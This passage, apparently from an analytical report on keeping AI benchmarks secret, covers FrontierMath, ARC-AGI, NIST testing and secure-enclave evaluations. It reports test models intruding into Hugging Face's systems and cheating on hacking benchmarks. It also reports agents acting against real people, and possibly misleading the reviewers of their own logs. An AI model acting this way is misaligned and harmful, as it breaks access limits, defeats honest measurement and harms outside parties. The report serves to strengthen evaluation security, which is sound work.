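The corrections explain part of the jump between the two versions, but not all of it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems in the old Tier 4. Suppose that none of those 18 was among the seven problems Epoch removed, and that the model would have solved all twelve corrected problems as well. Even under these generous assumptions, it would have solved 30 of the remaining 41, or 73%. The newer models scored higher than that, so they must also have been better at mathematics.

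When Epoch released version 2, the lead went to a model from Anthropic, which had no special access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 12 June that Claude Fable 5 topped the leaderboards. It is hard to say how much the corrections contributed, since Fable 5 was also a new model. But if OpenAI's access to the solutions had given it a large advantage, Anthropic's model shouldn't have come first. By September GPT-6 Astra led on Tier 4, apparently by three problems out of 41, a margin that could easily be due to luck.

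### What right answers leave open

A model can find a shortcut to solving a problem even when the problem has been kept secret. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI's initial review suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Using it was within the rules, but it meant that the problem didn't measure what its author had intended.

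Other models solved problems by calculation where the author expected a proof. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, told Epoch that models had solved two of his problems with valid numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another author thought models kept failing his problem because they relied on a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. A custodian learns how models succeed or fail in these ways only by showing their work to the problem's author, which Epoch does for some of the notable solutions.

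The last unsolved problem in Tier 4 was also one of Pantone's. GPT-6 Astra solved it in September 2026, and Pantone said that this time the method was close to his own.

### A test near its ceiling

After that solution, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, because models had by then solved every problem in it at least once. That is a looser standard than a perfect score. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so it missed one that had been solved in another attempt.

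FrontierMath can no longer rank the best models. A better model than Astra could solve at most one more problem on Tier 4, and a difference of one problem could be due to chance in a single run. The held-out comparison no longer works for new models either, because their scores are so high that a leak would make little visible difference. FrontierMath is still useful for testing cheaper or smaller models that solve perhaps half of it, and for showing how fast scores have risen from 5% in July 2025. It could also show how much computing power a model needs to reach a given score.

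The strongest reason for keeping Tier 4 secret has gone, so there is now less to lose from publishing it and letting outsiders check the remaining answers. The problems could still be useful for testing weaker models, and publication would end that. Epoch can't decide alone, at least for the 300 core problems, because OpenAI owns them. A custodian that wants to choose when to publish a test set has to secure that right in the contract, before anyone knows how long the questions will stay useful.

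Epoch has meanwhile turned to problems with no answer to keep secret. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski of Epoch and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, describes a test of 68 open questions they selected from 652 associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other systems solved none.

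Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* makes the test's 68 problems and code public. Nobody had solved the problems when the test was made in August 2026, so there were no answers to leak, and it doesn't matter who holds the questions. A sponsor could read them all without gaining much. It could still spend heavily on these problems in particular, and once someone publishes a proof, later models can train on it.

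A computer check doesn't guarantee a sound test either, because the checker accepts any valid proof of the statement it receives, even if the statement isn't what the mathematicians meant. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch had an AI system translate the other 18. Epoch warns that some of the translations may be wrong, but this time anyone who knows Lean can inspect them. Epoch has also started to audit benchmarks more widely through an initiative called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

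## Test sets exposed during testing: ARC-AGI and ExploitGym

Epoch's contract gave OpenAI most of FrontierMath. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts donations from AI developers but gives its sponsors no sealed tasks. However, it must send tasks to a developer's servers whenever it tests a closed model. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, the models being tested tried to obtain the solutions.

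### Three sets of games

ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar puzzle from very little information. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the games into three sets.

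| Set | Games | Who sees it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Showing what the test is like, never official scores |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize and the servers of the developers it tests | Ranking commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few partners | Judging its prize competition |

ARC Prize itself chooses which commercial models to test and runs them on the semi-private set through each developer's API. The set is only semi-private because developers' servers receive the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks as ones that "carry some risk of leakage" and its 120 private tasks as "theoretically free from leakage".

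Closed models don't take the fully private test. For that test, competitors submit programs that run on Kaggle without internet access, according to the guide *Navigating ARC-AGI*. Under the 2025 rules (ARC Prize, 2025), entrants saw their scores on semi-private tasks during the contest. After it closed, they received one score on the private tasks, but only if they had published their code. The single final run limits lucky scores, but the arrangement suits only developers willing to publish their code.

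### What developers have to agree to

ARC Prize's testing policy requires every developer to agree not to keep any of the data. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model's searches could put a task on the open web. If a developer targets the sealed tasks, ARC Prize can remove its scores and bar it permanently. Staff with a personal interest in a developer take no part in decisions about it. Three outside academics review the policy but not each result.

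Under the policy, developers also should not use the test for repeated rounds of tuning. However, ARC Prize has to publish an unreleased model's score only if the model is released, within 30 days of the release. A developer could apparently have several versions tested and release one, and ARC Prize would never have to publish the other scores. ARC Prize can refuse such requests, but a rule that every score must eventually be published would be safer, both here and on Chatbot Arena.

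ARC Prize can't check that a developer has deleted the tasks, but it can decline to send them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize withheld the tasks from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required the company to retain the questions. ARC Prize later gave a score of around 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so the two sides presumably agreed on terms. Until then, the public had no verified ARC score for a leading model.

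The other defence is to replace the test about once a year, before the old tasks have passed through too many servers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### Overfitting without a leak

ARC Prize has published evidence that models train on ARC material. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The tasks contain only numbers, and the prompt didn't refer to ARC or colours, but the model matched the numbers to the right colours. It could have learned this matching from the public tasks, so the evidence doesn't show that the sealed tasks leaked. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that models were overfitting to the first two versions of ARC-AGI, and said it couldn't tell whether developers intended this.

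The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could do this without seeing a sealed task. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the answers, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats this until there are millions of examples. If the sealed tasks resemble the public ones, the model will have practised something close to each of them, which is the problem of the predictable template again. ARC Prize responded by making the sealed games in version 3 unlike the public ones, and by publishing far fewer tasks than in ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public tasks for each private one.

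That may not have been enough. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. Unlike earlier models, it was developed after the format became public. The Decoder also reports its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one odd game could be an isolated failure. Ning later agreed that the model had improved more broadly, though much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on similar games would explain this pattern even if no test games had leaked.

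A program that has never seen the sealed tasks can also score very well. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Competitors build their programs specifically for ARC puzzles, so the score is weak evidence of general intelligence, but a leak through a developer's API is unlikely to explain it.

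To detect leaks, ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. If models do better on the public tasks and the gap then narrows, the semi-private ones may have leaked. The method depends on knowing how hard the two sets are, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts. In April it called the public games in version 3 "materially easier" than the private ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fitted that description, scoring 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. In its current policy, ARC Prize calls the public games harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher.

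By ARC Prize's own method, a reversal like that would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove a leak, since stronger models may simply find different games hard. Human results could help settle the question, because about 500 members of the public tried the games before release and none of them could have trained on a leaked copy. If they also found the public games harder, a leak probably didn't cause the reversal.

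### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 semi-private games. The difference came from the harness, ARC Prize's word for the scaffold through which a model takes the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

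| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, provider adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher and cost less at every level of effort. The 99.9% is the best of six scores, and ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two within that column could be luck. The gap between the harnesses is far too large to be luck.

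Forgetting lowers a model's score on this test because the score depends on how many moves the model makes. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the typical human number of moves by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. A model that forgets what a button does has to use extra moves to find out again, and it may never finish the game. With 80 public and semi-private games and six levels of effort, there should be 480 combinations, and the model solved only 167 of them with each of the two harnesses. Since it solved nearly all the semi-private games with the adapter, most of the points lost with the standard harness probably came from unfinished games.

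ARC Prize originally refused to use any harness for official scores. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on other games. On one game, the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reasonably took this as a sign that such scores reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

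In July, OpenAI raised a different objection, arguing in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the official software threw away reasoning that its models normally keep. With two settings from OpenAI's ordinary API, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set this beside Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score came from the semi-private games, so the fair comparison is with Sol's own 13.3% on the public games without those settings.

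François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if the settings and cost are reported, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. This distinction seems sensible. Giving every model the same harness favours models that write good notes, so it doesn't make the test neutral. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. However, ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it knows less about how the model reached its score.

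The choice can also change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that in the 4 December results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which no other model had done. A custodian with no stake in either company would still have to decide which figure to put at the top.

ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is better than choosing one. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026), but anyone could look up the other score. The timing was less satisfactory, because ARC Prize accepted the new condition after a developer had shown how much it would gain. Continuing to report the old measure reduces the harm this does.

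ARC Prize also needs to explain why all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $10,000, the limit its policy sets for a semi-private run. Spending can greatly affect scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version's semi-private tasks at about $200 a task, and 88% at about $20,000. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, so a custodian has to record the model version as well as the budget and the harness.

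The adapter raises a custody question too. If the developer's software stores the reasoning between moves, it may also store descriptions of sealed games, at least until each game ends. The agreement with the developer should state where that material is kept and when it is deleted.

### When the model goes looking for the answers

OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models it was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained solutions to ExploitGym.

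Researchers at four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, designed ExploitGym, as Willison notes. It has nearly 900 problems based on real software flaws. Custody was split between Hugging Face, which had the solutions in its production database, and OpenAI, which ran the test on its own models with its own version of the scoring code.

The dates come from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Willison and OpenAI.

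| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The models enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a fuller account |
| 28 July | OpenAI says it has deactivated the unreleased model involved |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI says its security team also noticed something unusual internally, but Hugging Face had already begun responding by the time the two companies spoke. An organization that stores test answers therefore needs its own monitoring, because it may not know that a test is under way.

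OpenAI later changed its account of why the models hacked Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, the models already had a shortcut to valid answers and were trying to find out how the test was scored, and the intrusion didn't improve their scores. OpenAI also traced the incident to May, when staff had seen related behaviour but missed its significance. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the records. Both relied heavily on AI to read the records, including one of the models involved, and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

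OpenAI encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, but didn't say in its July statements whether it had discarded the affected scores. It should have discarded them, even if the intrusion didn't raise them, because a score reached by a shortcut doesn't measure the skill ExploitGym is meant to test.

Impossible tasks may also have encouraged cheating, since a persistent model that can't solve a task may look for the answer elsewhere. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that ExploitGym's designers estimate only 60–70% of its tasks are solvable in the standard setup. Impossible tasks are a less likely explanation for the July incident under the revised account, in which the models already had answers, but custodians should still remove any they can identify.

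Clinical trials offer little guidance here because they have to guard only against people, since a drug cannot read the allocation list. A tested model may look for the answers even if nobody at the company wants it to, and a data-retention agreement with its developer won't stop it. Using an independent tester isn't enough either, as OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside organisations. Custodians also can't treat this as unforeseeable. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that earlier tests had already shown that such models were capable of an attack like this.

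For a test with fixed questions, the custodian can keep the answer key and scoring code on a machine the model can't reach, and mark the model's answers after the run. A game is harder to protect because its program contains the winning conditions and has to respond to every move. The custodian can run that program on a separate machine and send the model only the picture after each move. This separation matters more if the custodian runs the model on its own computers, where the model may be closer to the answers than on the developer's.

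## Bringing the model to the test: NIST and secure enclaves

ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to developers' servers because the developers of closed models won't send their models to ARC Prize. Face recognition companies do send their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which runs it on photographs that the companies never receive. In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tried a compromise for AI models by putting a model and a set of test questions into a secure enclave, which was supposed to keep each side from reading what the other had supplied.

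### How NIST tests face recognition software

A developer writes its software as a library, code that other programs can call, using the inputs and outputs that NIST specifies. NIST runs the library on its own photographs and measures how often it misses a match or makes a false one. NIST can do this without knowing how the software works.

NIST calls the photographs "sequestered", meaning that developers can't get them for training or testing. The main set contains 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people (NIST, 2020), and smaller sets contain webcam and side-view pictures. Another set contains press and amateur photographs from the internet. Developers could have trained on some of those, but they don't know which ones NIST chose.

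NIST publishes the test plan but not the photographs. For a 2024 test on video, it took comments on a draft plan until 29 February and issued the final version on 7 March (NIST, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024). Entrants signed a participation agreement, and NIST gave them a validation package and instructions for encrypting their submissions. An older plan, *CHEXIA-FACE* (Grother and Ngan, 2016), has a similar order, with the final version due a month before developers could first submit software. The developer therefore has to commit to a version of its software before NIST runs it on any photographs, much as the hernia surgeons had to enrol a patient before the telephone service gave them an assignment.

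NIST also limits developers to one submission every four calendar months in its main continuous tests, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), and it can change the limit at any time. At that rate, Meta would have needed almost nine years to test the 27 versions it entered on Chatbot Arena within a few months.

The large photo sets also reduce the effect of luck. If a program fails on 1% of a million independent searches, the standard error is about 0.01 percentage points. The best of 15 equally good versions, or five years of submissions, would then look only about 0.02 points better than it really is. On the 1,000-question test in the best-of-27 calculation, picking the best of just ten versions added 2.2 points.

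NIST publishes accuracy results alongside the developers' names. In November 2018, it released results for 127 algorithms from 41 developers, an average of about three each, so readers could see some of a developer's weaker entries as well as its best. By 2021, it was also publishing report cards for individual algorithms and figures for speed and computing resources (NIST, 2021).

Secrecy isn't complete, because developers learn something from each result. In 2018 NIST ran three phases of testing and gave developers technical feedback between them. A developer can use it to fix a real weakness or to tune its software to NIST's particular pictures, and a better score could come from either. Adding new kinds of photographs helps, and NIST did this in 2020 with pictures taken for visas and at borders.

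Because NIST holds both the software and the photographs, it can also investigate questions that developers would rather avoid and could leave out if they chose their own benchmarks. In December 2019, for example, it published a study of whether errors differed between demographic groups, covering nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images.

### Why a public body can hold the photographs for years

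The face recognition tests were still running in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported new entrants that month and little change at the top of the rankings.

NIST has some advantages that the custodian of an AI test usually lacks. It sells no face recognition software. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the test that Grother and Ngan planned, and because the department uses this technology, it has more to gain from an accurate score than from a flattering one. The photographs are also easy to reuse, since two photographs of the same person supply both a question and its answer, while a new FrontierMath problem may take a mathematician weeks to write. Most of the photographs show private individuals, so NIST would have good reason to keep them secret even if no developer wanted to train on them, and there's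 less pressure to release them once the test gets old.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the labels. If NIST's records list one person under two names, a correct match counts as an error, and only NIST can find out. A few labeling mistakes matter much less in a set of millions of photographs than they did among FrontierMath's 48 private Tier 4 problems, but they could still matter when the best programs hardly ever fail.

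### What frontier developers won't hand over

NIST's method works for open-weight AI models. CAISI, which is part of NIST, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers itself, without sending the test tasks to DeepSeek.

The owners of closed models have stronger reasons to refuse than a face recognition company does. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the weights matter for national security as well as commercially, and that a company may want to keep them from some of its own staff. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could use them for far more purposes than a face recognition library, which does one narrow job.

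Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that some outside evaluators do get weights, which they need for safety work that examines the model's internals. But such access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as those working as its employees, and these ties make them less independent as testers. Trask and colleagues know of no outsider who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

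A custodian can copy much of NIST's practice without having the model's weights. It can publish the test plan in advance, limit submissions and report results for several versions from each developer. But it can't keep the questions away from the developer or know that every run used the same version, as NIST can by holding the software.

### How the UK and US institutes protect their tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models from the main developers, often before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) suggests that evaluators can protect their tests through measures such as non-logging guarantees, in which the developer promises not to record the questions. AISI also wanted to agree with companies on how much to tell them about its methods, without revealing everything.

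Inside the institute, only people on a named list can see a given kind of sensitive material. Staff give each major AI company and each pre-release test its own code name. These measures protect the companies' unreleased models at least as much as the institute's questions, but they do little to stop a developer from keeping a copy of the questions.

AISI's other precautions are closer to those of a clinical trial. Before it gets access to a model, it writes down the method, the scoring and the general form of the results, and drafts the report. It leaves the final prompts and settings open, since staff can work those out only by trying the model. To avoid inflating the score, they do this on one set of tasks and score the model on another.

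More recently, the institute has had to protect its tests from the models. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In an experiment it described in April, an AI agent inside a sealed-off test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Code names don't hide a tester's identity if the model can work it out from what it finds on the computer. AISI had taken initial countermeasures against such discoveries.

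In August the institute disclosed that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most evaluation work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The changes were meant to protect outsiders, but the internet restrictions should also make it harder for an agent to look up answers or post the tasks online.

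CAISI combines public benchmarks with private ones, some of which it built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's report on earlier DeepSeek models. In May 2026 CAISI described two of its tests, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated, though it noted that the ARC tasks might have reached a limited number of third parties. It also reported PortBench scores for closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those tasks have presumably been on the developers' servers, and calling them uncontaminated depends partly on trusting the developers.

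A custodian can also leak answers by accident. While running Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, CAISI found that AI agents had discovered a solution to one puzzle that someone had left in a configuration file. In guidance from late 2025, CAISI said it was moving its coding tests fully offline, but its hacking tests would still let models install software and visit approved websites. It also suggested adding checks hidden from the model to catch programs that simply contain the expected outputs.

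The same guidance contains a good argument against too much secrecy. SWE-bench publishes records of what models did during the test. After someone discovered that models could find the real fix in a project's history, outsiders used those records to work out how much the flaw had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' records that they had run the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. For a sealed test, CAISI suggested publishing the records for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret.

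### How an enclave proves what it is running

When the institutes test a closed model through the developer's servers, they still depend on the developer's promises. Secure enclaves are meant to let the evaluator check the promise about logging instead of trusting it.

Trask and colleagues explain how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signed message came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. A technician who removed the memory from the machine would get only scrambled data.

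Encrypting the memory doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions out, so the evaluator needs to know which program is there. The signed proof of this is called attestation. As the computer starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint (a hash) of the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the complete set. Changing even one character of a program changes its fingerprint. Before sending anything secret, the evaluator makes three checks:

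1. The signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate.
2. The report includes a random number that the evaluator has just chosen, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
3. Every fingerprint matches the software the evaluator agreed to.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

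A matching fingerprint shows that the software is the expected version, but the evaluator still has to know what that version does. If the source code is public, anyone can read it to find out. If the build is also reproducible, anyone can compile the code into an identical file and check its fingerprint, so one honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution. However, the chip maker's low-level code is closed, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for that part.

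From this, Trask and colleagues conclude that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's protection. That's true only if the hardware and software have no exploitable faults, as the researchers partly acknowledge. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an account of an earlier pilot by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, lists several past attacks on such chips, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from things like how long an operation takes. Someone who finds a new attack doesn't need the chip maker's help.

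### The steps of a double-blind evaluation

A developer and an evaluator also have to hide things from each other, which is harder than hiding them from a cloud company. The pilot used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets organisations run approved calculations on data they don't share. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the test code.
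2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, each party supplies a mock version of what it is hiding, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs. The other side uses this to write code that will work with the real thing.
5. Both parties upload their code, weights and questions through encrypted connections.
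6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them.

The parties then shut the enclave down.

The sixth step is the difficult one, because a developer may consider the code that runs its model as secret as the weights, but the evaluator has to make sure that this code won't copy the questions out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code. The enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data anywhere. An evaluator could hide parts of its test code in the same way.

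In Bucknall and colleagues' notation, the enclave doesn't change the parties' secrets, $P_M$ and $P_E$, but it reduces what each party requires from the other, $R_M$ and $R_E$. $R_E$ no longer includes the weights, because the evaluator needs only the model's answers and the attestation, and $R_M$ no longer includes the questions, because the developer doesn't need to read them. If the code can be checked without being revealed, $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both empty, which solves the mutual privacy problem.

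### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026 in a post titled *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and Trask and colleagues' paper gives a fuller account. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret, on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, with hidden prompts for the official test and others for practice (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). A developer that had the hidden prompts could train its model to refuse those in particular while leaving it just as willing to answer similar ones.

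Several organisations shared the custodian's work. MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. Their writers had signed confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons hadn't shared the prompts widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its own staff then graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and AVERI couldn't see the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test of the same model, with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

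The paper shows that two organisations could run a secret test on a secret model, but it reports no scores from either test, so the results can't be compared with those of an ordinary test through Google's API. Such a comparison would be useful because a model might behave differently inside an enclave if the software around it had changed.

"Double-blind" also means something different here than in medicine. AVERI's graders apparently knew whose model they were grading, since there was only one. Clinical trialists would call them unblinded assessors, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that such assessors exaggerate treatment effects when the outcome depends on judgement, as the harmfulness of a response often does. A custodian with several models could mix their responses and remove the names before grading, which needs no special hardware.

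### How much the pilot relied on Google

Google owned both the model AVERI was testing and the cloud service that hosted the enclave. The argument that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude is therefore less reassuring here than it would be if the cloud company had no interest in the test.

Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses, all of which increase the evaluator's dependence on Google:

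- Part of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open libraries would have taken too much engineering. AVERI couldn't inspect all of it, and the list of approved functions didn't cover it all. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- Outsiders can't independently reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. The source is open, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but nobody else can compile the same file and compare fingerprints.
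- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The intended design lets each participant check the report without relying on a central service.

The first weakness matters most for the questions. Google's uninspected code had to handle the prompts, so it was still in both $P_M$ and $R_E$. It communicated with the rest of the software through a channel inside the machine instead of a network connection, which makes a leak less likely. But AVERI had to rely partly on Google's word, as an evaluator does with a promise not to log questions.

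None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. A leak would have required someone to hide code that sent the prompts out or to tamper with the attestation, both more deliberate acts than leaving a server's logging on. The pilot was probably a real improvement on an ordinary API test for preventing accidental leaks, but it was a smaller improvement against a developer determined to cheat.

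The paper isn't an independent assessment either. Fifteen of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Google was among the early funders of PySyft, though OpenMined credits the foundation Coefficient Giving with the multi-year support behind this work. The paper also has authors from AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute. It discloses the weaknesses plainly, but a review by a security group with no part in the project would still be worth more than another statement from the participants.

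### Whether larger models would fit

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond that size and that the next step is to link many protected machines. According to the account of the earlier pilot, linking machines creates new ways to leak information, such as through the timing of messages between processors.

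The computing overhead seems small, since Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5%. They say the main obstacles are legal agreements and code review, and they hope evaluators will eventually need to check only something like the padlock in a web browser. That seems optimistic when each side brings new code to a test, because somebody still has to read that code.

They also speculate that enclaves could help test models with dangerous hacking skills. If a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, they write, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. But the chip maker's report describes the software as it was loaded, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave has signed its fingerprint. A model that found a similar opening could presumably do the same. An enclave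 would need continuous checks to catch that, and the models' behavior in the Hugging Face incident is a reason to want those checks before relying on enclaves for these tests.

### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic

OpenMined had tried the basic arrangement two years earlier with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. The test used only public material. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

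Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Agreement would take much longer with a secret model, unfamiliar code and lawyers on both sides, and Trask and colleagues don't report a comparable time for the 2026 pilot.

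| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (secret weights) |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, and a private Singaporean set |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia services | Google services |
| Developer's code | Open to review | Partly uninspected |

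The 2024 pilot was in some ways the better test of independence, because Microsoft supplied neither the model nor the questions, while the 2026 pilot better tested whether companies would trust an enclave with something valuable. An obvious next step is to combine the two by testing a secret model on secret questions in a cloud that neither side owns. The developer might object to putting its weights on a rival's computers, but enclaves are meant to make this safe.

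### What an enclave can't take over from a custodian

Isaac and colleagues say that double-blind evaluations remove the need to choose between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. That is a fair description of the design. The table compares whom each side must trust under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
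| Developer's API | The developer's promise not to keep the questions, and its word about which model answered | Very little |
| Software sent to the evaluator, as at NIST | Very little | The evaluator's promise not to copy or leak the software |
| Enclave as designed | The chip makers and the code it has approved | The chip makers and the code it has approved |
| Enclave as piloted in 2026 | The chip makers, Google's uninspected code and Google's attestation service | The chip makers and the code it has approved |

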